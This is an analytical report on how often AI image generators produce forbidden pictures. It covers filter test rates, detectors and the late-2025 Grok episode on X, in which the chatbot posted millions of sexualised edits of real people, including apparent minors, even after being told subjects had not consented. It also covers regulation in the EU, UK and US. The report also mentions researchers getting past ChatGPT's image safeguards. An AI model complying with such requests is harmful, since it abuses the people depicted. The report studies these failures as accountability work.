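Leng and colleagues also tested the apparent gender of people in the sexual pictures, using ten explicit prompts that did not mention gender. Two people labelled the results. TokenFlow could not produce explicit pictures. About 80 percent of the people in Bagel's pictures looked female, compared with 63 percent for VILA-U, 56 percent for Janus and 18 percent for Janus Pro. With only ten prompts, these figures are rough, but the range is wide enough to suggest that the models differ greatly in which gender they depict when the prompt doesn't specify one.

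These results don't measure commercial services, where the filters would be on. They are more relevant to people who run their own copies, and they show how much a company's filters have to block if it builds a product on such a model. A company also can't assume that a more capable generator will be safer by default.

### Differences between languages

The language of the prompt can also change the results. When Leng and colleagues translated one set of prompts into Chinese, neither diffusion model produced unsafe pictures, because their output was damaged or unrelated to the prompts. Janus, Janus Pro and VILA-U, which interpreted the prompts more accurately, produced unsafe pictures 18 to 24 percent of the time.

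An older study, Pladet's 2024 master's thesis *Unsafe Synthetic Image Generation* at Delft University of Technology, tested the filters themselves on DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Pladet wrote 500 plainly worded prompts on violence and 500 on sex in both English and Dutch. The services blocked between 0 and 95 percent of them, depending on the generator, subject and language. For sexual prompts, the block rates in the two languages differed by 1 percentage point on one generator and 47 on the other.

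Pladet found that, in most cases, less blocking in one language did not mean more unsafe output. Both generators tested are long out of date, so the study is mainly a reason for companies to test every language they serve rather than rely on English results.

### Pictures that deceive

Deceptive pictures are the hardest to count because a harmless picture can become deceptive when someone posts it. A picture of a flooded street is an acceptable illustration for a disaster novel, but it becomes misinformation if a user posts it as a photograph of last night's storm. OpenAI's political category catches some obvious cases, but no test on finished pictures can count the false claims that users add later.

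Viewers can try to identify such pictures with detectors, which estimate whether an image came from a generator. Leng and colleagues gave the same seven models 2,000 ordinary captions and ran the 14,000 pictures through four detectors, two of them commercial. The detectors generally performed worse on pictures from the newer designs. On one collection, a freely available detector flagged only 48 percent of Janus's pictures and 60 percent of VILA-U's as artificial, but more than 81 percent of each diffusion model's.

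The main problem was outdated training data. When the researchers trained another detector on pictures from all seven models, it recognised more than 90 percent of the pictures from each. When they trained it only on Janus's pictures, it was nearly perfect on Janus but poor on the others. Detectors will therefore tend to do worse on new generators until their makers train them on pictures from those generators.

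OpenAI marks its pictures as it makes them. Images 2.5 attaches information about a picture's origin in an industry format called C2PA and adds SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind. These marks remove the need to guess whether a picture is AI-generated, but only if a website or viewer checks for them, and they don't help with pictures from generators that don't add them.

### Why the rates can't form a league table

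OpenAI's 1.09 percent and Janus Pro's 61 percent aren't directly comparable. OpenAI tested a whole service with its filters on, while Leng and colleagues tested models with the filters off. The two tests also used different prompts and judges.

The choice of denominator can make an equally large difference. OpenAI's test of Images 2.0 in standard mode gives three failure rates. The generator drew a forbidden picture 22 percent of the time, the filters missed 3.9 percent of those pictures, and 0.87 percent of all the pictures were both forbidden and missed. All three figures are correct, so a company could report whichever looked best.

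Even one company's results for the same product can differ. In April, OpenAI reported that 0.87 percent of the pictures from Images 2.0 got through. In September, when it used Images 2.0 as the baseline for version 2.5, it reported 1.64 percent. If the second test was about as large as the first, chance probably doesn't explain the difference. The prompts may have been harder, the grader may have been stricter, or OpenAI may have changed the filters in between.

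The definition of a failure can change as well. OpenAI says it has moved from checking whether a picture fits a forbidden category towards judging whether it poses a real risk of harm. This seems sensible, since a bloodstained bandage and a torture scene can both count as gore. But it also means that the failure rate can fall even if the generator's pictures haven't changed.

### Are newer generators safer?

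The fairest comparison comes from OpenAI's September test, because it used the same prompts and measures for old and new versions. Forbidden pictures got through for 1.64 percent of prompts with Images 2.0 and 1.09 percent with Sunburst. That is a third fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Flare matched Images 2.0 on violence, at 1.93 percent, and did slightly worse on wrongdoing.

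OpenAI did find statistically significant changes in what happened to the other prompts. The share that led to a harmless picture was 75.2 percent with Images 2.0, 77.0 percent with Sunburst and 79.4 percent with Flare, while blocks became less common. OpenAI made 60 comparisons without adjusting for their number, so about three could look significant by chance. In fact 12 did, which suggests that at least some of the changes are real.

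Newer generators can also produce kinds of forbidden material that older ones couldn't. Images 2.0 can draw dense, legible text and diagrams. OpenAI used prompts about making dangerous substances to generate infographics and other pictures, then asked a bioweapons expert to examine them. In a few cases, the expert found them accurate enough that they might help a novice. In response, OpenAI created a separate policy for such pictures and tested its filter on 772 of them, but it said only that the filter's recall and precision were comparable to those of its text filters.

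The evidence from OpenAI and from Leng and colleagues is reasonably consistent. A generator that interprets requests better can draw more of what the rules forbid, but a company can also use that ability to train it to recognise such requests and draw something else, as OpenAI did with thinking mode. Newer generators are therefore safer only if their makers train them to do this.

### From test rates to real pictures

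A fixed set of prompts also can't represent people who change their approach after each failure. B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026) reports that in June 2026 British researchers trying to defeat ChatGPT's safeguards obtained sexualised and graphically violent pictures. OpenAI said it had acted on the findings. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* reports that the company also said it combines automated filters with human oversight.

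The number of forbidden pictures depends on both how many people ask for them and how often the filters fail. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November, says that people create 4 billion pictures a week with its tools. If 1 in 10,000 requests resembled the prompts in the September test and 1.09 percent of those succeeded, users would receive about 4,400 forbidden pictures a week. If one in a million of the other requests produced a forbidden picture by accident, that would add about 4,000 more.

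Both of those shares are invented, and the total could easily be ten times higher or lower. OpenAI is in a much better position to estimate the total, because it monitors its live service and says it has studied how harm arises there. It could have people review a random sample of the pictures its filters allowed and publish the result with a margin of error. The review would have to protect users' privacy, and the sample would have to be very large. At one forbidden picture in 500,000, roughly the rate in this example, reviewers would have to look at about 1.5 million pictures to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one.

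## What did the sexualised images made with Grok show about safeguards?

Around the turn of 2026, Grok posted between 1.8 million and 3 million sexualised images on the social network X in about ten days, most of them of women. xAI, now SpaceXSI, had built a tool that would put a stranger in a bikini on request, and its rules did not clearly forbid this, so many of the images were probably not filter mistakes. The rules did forbid sexualised pictures of children, so the thousands of these that Grok posted were cases of under-blocking. After X restricted the tool in January, a much smaller share of the images Grok posted there were revealing, but Grok's separate app and website still made such images.

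### A tool for editing other people's photographs

xAI added a "spicy" mode to Grok's website in August 2025, according to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief by the European non-profit AI Forensics. The mode could generate adult content, including full nudity. Musk later said that American users who turned on the adult setting could make "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans", as in an R-rated film.

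Former employees described the preparations to Washington Post reporters Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. xAI at first told reviewers of Grok's output to skip sexual material so that the model would not learn to make it, but had dropped that precaution by the summer of 2025. One person who worked on the image generator had often seen requests to undress someone since the spring, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that the problem was visible inside the company more than six months before the public noticed.

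Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the tools could make illegal images of children or celebrities. xAI's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and they also had to prevent harms such as cyberweapons, so even fewer may have been working on images.

In December, xAI built the editing tool into X. PetaPixel's *X Users Have the Power to Edit Any Image Without Permission* (2025) describes an "Edit Image" icon that appeared over photographs and let any user type in a change. X did not ask the person in the photograph for permission or notify them. Musk advertised the tool on 25 December with a video in which a user adds two children to a picture of a couple.

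Users could also reply to someone's post, tag the @Grok account and ask for a new version of the picture. Grok then posted the result publicly, where the person in the photograph and her followers could see it. With most other generators, users who make an abusive picture in a private session have to post it themselves to humiliate anyone.

### The surge and the company's explanations

On 31 December, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days starting that day, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times the 311,762 it posted in the previous nine days, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) in the New York Times. Musk's post probably contributed to the increase, but the edit button was only days old and would have attracted users anyway.

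The first explanations came from the chatbot. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes a Grok post that said there had been "lapses in safeguards" and that they would be fixed urgently. Grok generates such posts in response to users, so they are poor evidence of what the company knew or was doing. On 3 January, Musk put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

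Later that month, Musk said Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that the company would fix any unexpected results that "adversarial hacking" might occasionally cause. AI Forensics found that Grok complied with simple requests, without any hacking. xAI repeatedly sent the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies" to journalists who asked for comment.

### What 20,000 images contained

AI Forensics published the first large study, *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), on 5 January. Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that @Grok had generated between 25 December and 1 January, and 50,000 posts from the same days that mentioned the account. At least a quarter of the posts asked for an image. Bouchaud did not search for particular subjects, so search terms such as "bikini" did not skew the sample towards sexualised images.

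A Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then judged what each image showed:

- 53 percent showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis, and 81 percent of those people presented as women.
- 2 percent showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger.
- 6 percent showed public figures, about a third of them politicians.

Bouchaud also found Nazi symbols and ISIS propaganda. Some of the requests named the symbols, so even a simple list of banned words could have blocked those requests.

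The collection of 20,000 images covered only the first two days of the surge and left out any that had disappeared before Bouchaud gathered the data on 2 January. About 8,500 users had requested the collected images, so a few very active users could have affected the percentages. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and got similar figures for clothing and gender. A sample that size has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which is good enough to confirm that roughly half the images showed people in minimal attire.

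The same check could not confirm the ages, because only about two of the 100 images would have shown anyone who looked 18 or younger. Age is also harder to judge than clothing. The women in the images had a median apparent age of 22.5, so many looked close enough to 18 that a small error could put them in the wrong group. The younger group also includes 18-year-olds, who are adults.

Because few of the images show minors, even a low error rate can mean that many of the flagged images show adults. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 images showed minors, and the model correctly flagged 180 of them but also flagged 1 percent of the other 19,800. It would flag 378 images, close to the study's 2 percent, and more than half would show adults. The model could also miss teenagers whom Grok had made to look older.

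The 2 percent includes every image the model judged to show a minor, sexualised or not. Bouchaud checked the flagged images by hand and found 30 of young women or girls, some very young, in minimal attire. This manual count is more reliable, but it is a minimum because the model may have judged other minors to be adults. Many of the other cases involved teenagers who had posted their own photographs with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then asked for degrading or sexual versions, and Grok made them.

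### Why the estimates range from 1.8 to 3 million

Conger and colleagues also estimated how many sexualised images Grok had posted, as did the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk had unsuccessfully sued in 2023 over its research on X.

| Source | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
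| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or 3 million |

The Center took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images and classified 12,995 of them as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Each image in the sample represents about 230 on X, which gives the total of 3 million sexualised images.

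The longer period explains little of the difference. If 41 percent of the Center's 4.6 million images were sexualised pictures of women, that would be 1.9 million, only slightly more than the Times's figure. Most of the difference must come from what each group counted. The Center included men and children, and it counted anyone in revealing clothing such as swimwear. The Times used one model to find women and another to classify the images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. It called its estimate conservative.

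None of these figures measures how many images were non-consensual. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, the Center did not examine the original photographs or prompts, or determine whether anyone had consented. Indicator, a publication about online deception, noticed that a sizable share of what it could see seemed to come from adult content creators, who may have been promoting themselves.

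Most of the other evidence suggests that consent was often missing. Bouchaud found that 95 percent of the posts mentioning @Grok were replies, and that in 97.5 percent of cases the user was replying to someone else. Those posts include ordinary questions to the chatbot, so the figures aren't rates for image requests. *Grok'd*, an analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience, found that 72 percent of 1,625 abusive requests concerned images of women. It covered only abusive requests, so it can show whom users targeted but not how common the abuse was.

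The Center's estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 pictures in its sample. Even if every picture was labelled correctly, sampling error means the true total could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The rate is about three times what Bouchaud found by hand. The Center used a broader definition and covered more of the surge, while Bouchaud looked only at images of people the model had flagged as young. Both had to judge age by appearance.

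All three analyses covered only what Grok posted publicly on X, so they don't show how many images people made privately in the app or on the website.

### What the first restriction changed

X restricted the tool twice in a week, creating a rough natural experiment in which researchers can compare what happened before and after each change.

X limited image generation by @Grok to paying subscribers on 8 or 9 January (reports differ on the date). Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the standalone app stayed free. Conger and colleagues reported that the number of images fell considerably. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards.

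A paywall reduces the number of people who can request images and may deter some of those who pay, because the company has their payment details. Unlike a filter, it does not separate sexualised requests from harmless ones. The British prime minister's spokesperson complained that X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service", according to Fortune (2026).

When AI Forensics measured again on 13 and 14 January, the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to less than 10 percent. If the total number of images had also halved, the number of such images would have fallen by at least 90 percent.

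This is the clearest improvement in the episode, but the cause is uncertain. The paywall may have kept out the users most likely to make such requests, or xAI may have adjusted its filters without announcing it. The trend for these pictures may also have been fading. Measurements from 7 and 10 January, just before and after the paywall, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

### What the second restriction changed

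X announced the second restriction late on 14 January, saying that @Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg Government confirmed that this applied to paying subscribers too. The company also promised to block such images in places where they were illegal, according to PBS.

The share of revealing images had already fallen when X announced the block, so the block cannot have caused the fall unless X had quietly switched it on earlier. That seems doubtful, because The Washington Times (2026) noted multiple reports the next day that it was not yet working. Conger and colleagues found that, a week later, @Grok was ignoring most requests for bikinis but still putting women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The filter may therefore have depended more on the type of garment than on whether the person pictured had agreed.

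The app and website changed much less. On 19 January, AI Forensics analysed 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. Some contained deepfakes of politicians or people who appeared to be minors, which it reported to the French authorities. AI Forensics didn't explain how it selected the conversations, and many of them may have shown imaginary adults, which xAI allowed. The result shows that the tool could still make such material, but the result can't be compared with the falling percentage on X.

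Journalists got mixed results. Grok refused the one sexual prompt that Euronews tried on 20 January (Desmarais, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok still being used to generate explicit images*). But Siddiqui and colleagues reported that American users could still create revealing images of real people in the app after the announcement.

The most careful retest is Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked the chatbot for sexualised or humiliating versions. They often said that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results:

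| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

The drop is weak evidence of improvement, because a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed the model or its policies, and the company didn't answer.

In the first batch, Grok produced the requested pictures in 45 cases. The reporters had warned it in 31 of these that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 that the picture would be used to degrade them. Grok made these pictures despite having information that a filter usually lacks.

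OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests, which shows that xAI's competitors already had safeguards that could stop them. Reuters did not test harmless edits, so the comparison doesn't show whether the other companies' systems also refused those, such as putting a swimmer in a swimsuit for her own club's poster.

Grok failed to produce a sexualised image 24 times across both batches, but it responded that the request was inappropriate only seven times. In other cases it returned an error, did not respond or drew somebody else. A filter may have blocked some of these requests and ordinary faults may have stopped others, so not every failed request should be counted as a working safeguard.

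### What happened later in 2026

About two months after the first complaints, X added a setting that stops Grok from editing a photograph. Users have to turn it on separately for each picture they upload, according to AI Productivity's *X Lets You Block Grok From Editing Your Photos*. The setting could help a cautious person with a new photograph, but it leaves most people unprotected because they have to find it and remember to use it.

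In June, Wired journalists found sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. The deepfakes disappeared after the journalists asked about them, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. The site had failed to remove these images, but that doesn't by itself show how often Grok was still making new ones.

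The January paywall applied only on X, so the Grok app might have served as a comparison group for the restrictions, but no one had measured the app's output in the same way beforehand. Some users may also have moved to the app when X became stricter. xAI could check this by comparing accounts in its records, but outsiders can't.

### Product choices and filter mistakes

xAI's January 2025 policy did not explicitly ban undressing real people. If that version still applied at the end of the year, a picture that put an adult stranger in a bikini may not have broken it. Even a filter that enforced the policy perfectly could have let a great many of the 3 million images through.

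The decisions that mattered for these images were about the product. xAI let people edit strangers' photographs, posted the results in public and did not notify the person depicted. It could have changed any of these without a better classifier. According to Indicator, CNN reported that shortly before the surge, Musk had expressed frustration about restrictions on Grok's image and video tools. Siddiqui and colleagues reported that Grok's average daily downloads were 72 percent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period of December. The company clearly gained users during the scandal, but this doesn't prove it planned to.

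The pictures of children, by contrast, appeared to violate xAI's own policy, and the company later took down the ones described in Bloomberg's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026). Outsiders can't tell whether xAI's filters missed these pictures or xAI had no filter that could have caught them, because the output would look the same in either case.

Allowing adult material also made filtering harder. If a service lets users undress real adults in images, a classifier that mistakes a girl of 16 for a woman of 20 will let through an illegal image. That mistake doesn't matter if the service refuses every request to undress a real person. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford University, told Business Insider that companies without a hard line on unpleasant material face "a more complex problem with more gray areas".

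X's checks on uploads could not make up for this. The site usually found CSAM by matching it with known images, so it would miss a newly edited photograph. Removal was also slow. On 15 January, 29 percent of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Even when a post was gone, its image could remain available at a direct web address.

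SpaceXSI says that classifiers screen every prompt before Grok generates an image and check every output afterwards, according to a statement quoted by Silverman (2026) in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*. The company says it tightened its protections after people found ways to misuse the tool "earlier this year". In the statement, it doesn't give an error rate or say which of these classifiers were running in December 2025.

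### Investigations in Europe and Asia

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions. India's technology ministry ordered X to remove unlawful content and review how Grok worked, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), it decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction for this case, and announced that its researchers would test X and Grok on X with their own accounts. These tests could be more informative than the outside studies because Ofcom can also demand information from X.

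In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the handling of complaints about it, setting aside its questions about child users without clearing X. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that a flaw had made some age-restricted pornography visible to accounts without a verified age, and that X fixed it immediately. The flaw was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom had not yet reached a provisional finding on illegal content and planned another update before the end of the year.

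The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve its documents about Grok and opened a formal investigation on 26 January. The case was still unresolved on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) criticised X's three annual risk reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. None of the reports had assessed Grok, although X had named generative AI in general as a significant risk, as AI Forensics points out. One report had classed the spread of CSAM as a "low risk item".

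The Commission's fine of 120 million euros against X, from late 2025, concerns separate breaches such as misleading blue checkmarks, according to Cook and Chan (2026) in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. French authorities began investigating the deepfakes on 2 January and searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, according to Branch (2026) in *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma*.

### Lawsuits in the United States

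California's attorney general sent X and xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January, and 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI to ask how it would prevent sexualised images made with Grok. Oregon and Virginia sued Musk's companies on 23 November. The two states argue that the companies avoided safeguards when they designed Grok, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026).

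Oregon's complaint, which Silverman describes, alleges that xAI tested Grok too little before release and lacked adequate filters on prompts and outputs, and that the companies misled customers about Grok's safety. According to *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026), Virginia alleges that the companies saw "a market opportunity for more profits". SpaceXSI blames users who deliberately broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". That may be true of some users, but it does not fit the plain requests that Bouchaud collected or the Reuters tests.

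Oregon also points out that X Corp. and xAI sent 220,234 reports of suspected child exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in January, up from 116,850 in December. The increase coincided with the surge, but these totals cover far more than Grok's output, and closer attention to the problem could also have raised them. According to the complaint, fewer than 13,500 of the more than 135,000 reports that xAI submitted from 2025 onwards were initially usable, because the rest lacked information that investigators needed.

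Individuals have also sued. Three teenagers in Tennessee brought a case over illegal images, some of which abusers had made from one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs. *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos* (Robins-Early, 2026) reports that in September a survivor alleged Grok had used photographs of her to generate new illegal images. Musk has denied knowing of "any naked underage images" from Grok, but that denial does not cover most of the pictures in the studies, which showed people in bikinis or underwear.

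xAI has gone to court too. In July it sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, as Moon (2026), in *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*, reports. The lawsuit is consistent with Musk's position that users are responsible for what they make, but a victory would not settle whether Grok should have refused the man's requests.

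## What does the law now require of these platforms?

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI generators that lack adequate safeguards against CSAM or against realistic intimate images of real people made without their consent. The main American federal law on such images requires websites to remove them after a complaint. British law regulates the sites that host them. A new British offence covers tools built to make CSAM, but it had not taken effect by August. None of these laws requires a generator's maker to publish how often its filters fail.

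Some of the laws demand a result, some demand a process, such as assessing risks, and some demand only a reaction to a complaint.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it demands | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, ban | Companies that offer generators, and some users | A process judged by its result: safeguards that reliably prevent the material | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
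| EU AI Act, marking | Companies that offer generators | A result: machine-readable marks on output | The same | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Mainly sites where users share material, and search engines | A process, plus swift removal | Ofcom | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| UK Crime and Policing Act | Anyone who makes, possesses or supplies a tool made for creating CSAM | A result: no such tools | Police and courts | Five years in prison |
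| US Take It Down Act | Sites that host users' material or intimate images | A reaction: removal within 48 hours | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | $53,088 per violation |

### The European ban

The ban is part of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added it in July, and companies had until December to prepare. A company breaks the ban by selling a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden material. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces the wording that covers general-purpose generators. A company breaks the ban with one of these if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the company lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

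The regulation's introductory notes list measures that can count as safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, checking prompts, classifying output and detecting abusive users. The measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material.

The notes give no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". In January, Grok made most of the sexualised pictures that Reuters reporters requested, while three competitors' chatbots refused. If those pictures had shown what the ban covers, xAI could hardly have argued that its safeguards matched the state of the art. It is much less clear whether a company complies if its filters fail once in a thousand attempts. The European Commission is inviting comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027 (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts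 to apply*), and the final version could resolve some of this uncertainty.

The word "demonstrably" matters most for anyone who wants to know whether filters work. A company must test its safeguards to demonstrate that they prevent something, so the ban should produce more test results than existed before. But a company can comply by showing those results only to a regulator.

For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, which the regulation lists as the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity. Many of the images that Grok posted around the start of 2026 showed people in bikinis or underwear, so the ban would probably not have covered them, even if the people shown had not consented.

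Consent has to be explicit and specific to the new image. In *What does the EU ban on nonconsensual sexual AI content cover?*, Yokota (2026) points out that a person who makes a photograph public has not agreed to a sexual version of it, and that labelling the result as fiction doesn't remove the need for consent.

People who use a generator break the ban only if they intend to make the forbidden material. The AI Act calls these users "deployers", a term that also excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional activity. Criminal law, rather than the Act, therefore probably applies to someone who makes a fake nude from a neighbour's photograph at home.

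### Who enforces it

With some exceptions, the European Commission's AI Office supervises generators that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. It also has authority over generators, such as Grok on X, that are part of the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most of the rest, including small "nudify" sites that run on someone else's model. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court.

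For generators inside the largest platforms, the European Commission will start with the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires. This is useful only if the assessments cover the generator, and X's three annual reports did not assess Grok.

The Digital Services Act requires many online services to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automatic moderation. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring the evidence researchers need. However, it covers moderation of material that users supply, so it probably doesn't apply to a filter that checks a generator's own output. A social network may therefore have to publish an error rate for the filter on its users' posts but not for the one on its image generator.

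Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that the maximum fine for a large company is €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher, while for small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower. A company with a turnover of €5 billion could therefore pay up to €350 million, but a nudify business with a turnover of €5 million could pay no more than €350,000, which may not deter an owner the authorities can't find.

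NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudify sites were still online on the afternoon the ban took effect. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, about one in six of them from the EU. The only site that seemed to have gone was subject to Estonian law. It is far too early to judge the ban from one afternoon, but the Estonian case suggests that operators will comply first where European regulators can easily act against them.

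The marking rule took full effect on the same day. Companies whose generators were on the EU market before August must now mark synthetic text, pictures, audio and video so that software can recognise them. Marking doesn't prevent people from generating forbidden pictures, but it could help investigators count the AI-generated ones, since reports of CSAM often don't make clear whether an image came from a generator. The count would still miss pictures from nudify sites that ignore the rule.

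### Britain's two approaches

The Online Safety Act applies to services where users can share material with each other, to search engines and to sites that publish pornography. Services where users share material must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures against it and remove it swiftly once they know about it. On 9 September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures that stop illegal intimate images and deepfakes from spreading.

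In 2025, Ofcom proposed that some services use hash matching on intimate images of adults, as many already do for child sexual abuse material. This would spare victims from reporting every copy of a picture, but it wouldn't reduce the number of such images that generators make.

A generator that shows its output only to the person who typed the prompt may fall outside the Act. In February, Ofcom decided that it had jurisdiction over X in the Grok case, but not over xAI. The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April, may narrow this gap. It includes provisions on intimate images and AI chatbots, according to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*.

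The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or service "made or adapted for use for creating" CSAM images. A manager who consents to a company's offence is also guilty. In August, the official text still marked these sections as not in force.

The offence is narrower than the European ban in one respect. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes the offence's target as models optimised to create CSAM. An ordinary image generator with a poor filter was not made for that purpose, so its owner would probably not be guilty. The EU could fine the same owner if the filter's failure was foreseeable and repeatable. A UK prosecution would also examine the tool's purpose, so it would reveal little about how well filters work.

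### Permission to test

Researchers who test whether a generator can produce CSAM risk committing a crime by creating it. A UK government policy paper warns that without such tests, developers can't find out when their safeguards fail or check that a fix has worked.

In November 2025, the UK government proposed letting ministers designate AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, extended the plan to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images. A separate defence in the Act's sections on CSAM tools protects Ofcom's staff and people who help them with its online safety work.

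The European regulation's ban on CSAM is not meant to prevent legitimate tests of whether a system complies, where national law provides a defence for them. A researcher in a country without such a defence still can't safely run these tests.

Authorised testing could produce much better evidence than the other measures, because testers could measure real failures instead of proxies. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result, so the charities' tests would be more convincing. The public would learn the results only if the testers or the government published them, and they could publish a failure rate without revealing which prompts caused the failures.

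### American duties to remove

The Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images, real or synthetic, without consent. This part took effect in May 2025, according to *TAKE IT DOWN Act* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The act also requires platforms to set up a way for people to request removal, and gave them another year to do so.

According to the FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026), a platform has 48 hours after a valid request to remove the image and any identical copies it knows of. The FTC suggests numbering each request so that the person can track it, and it runs a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply.

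The removal rules can cover a generator if its service mainly offers a forum for users' own material, or if it publishes, hosts or makes available non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of its business. On 20 May, the day after enforcement began, the FTC (2026) issued a template for warning letters whose file name includes the word "nudify". The letter tells the recipient that it appears to lack a removal process. It does not object to making the images, because this part of the law doesn't forbid that.

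Records kept under the Act could show how many people asked for removal and how long they waited. A platform could meet every deadline even if the number of new images doubled. The records could not show how many images a generator's filter stopped or missed, because many victims never find the picture and others don't report it.

State laws add duties for chatbots that minors use. Under California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, the operator of a companion chatbot who knows that a user is a minor must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The wording doesn't clearly cover a sexual scene written as a story. The law also does little for children who claim to be adults, because the duty applies only when the operator knows the user is a minor.

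Injured users can sue under the California law for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Those counts could be useful for suicide prevention, but they don't measure how often a filter makes mistakes.

### One faked nude in three places

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague to an image editor, gets a realistic nude of her and posts it on a social network. She finds it and reports it at 9 a.m. on Monday.

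In the EU, a regulator could examine the editor as well as the network. It would ask whether other users could get such pictures with ordinary requests and what the company had done to prevent it. One bad picture wouldn't decide the case, because the legal test is whether the outcome is reproducible. The network must offer a way to report the picture and can become liable if it knows the picture is illegal and doesn't act promptly. However, the Digital Services Act sets no deadline in hours.

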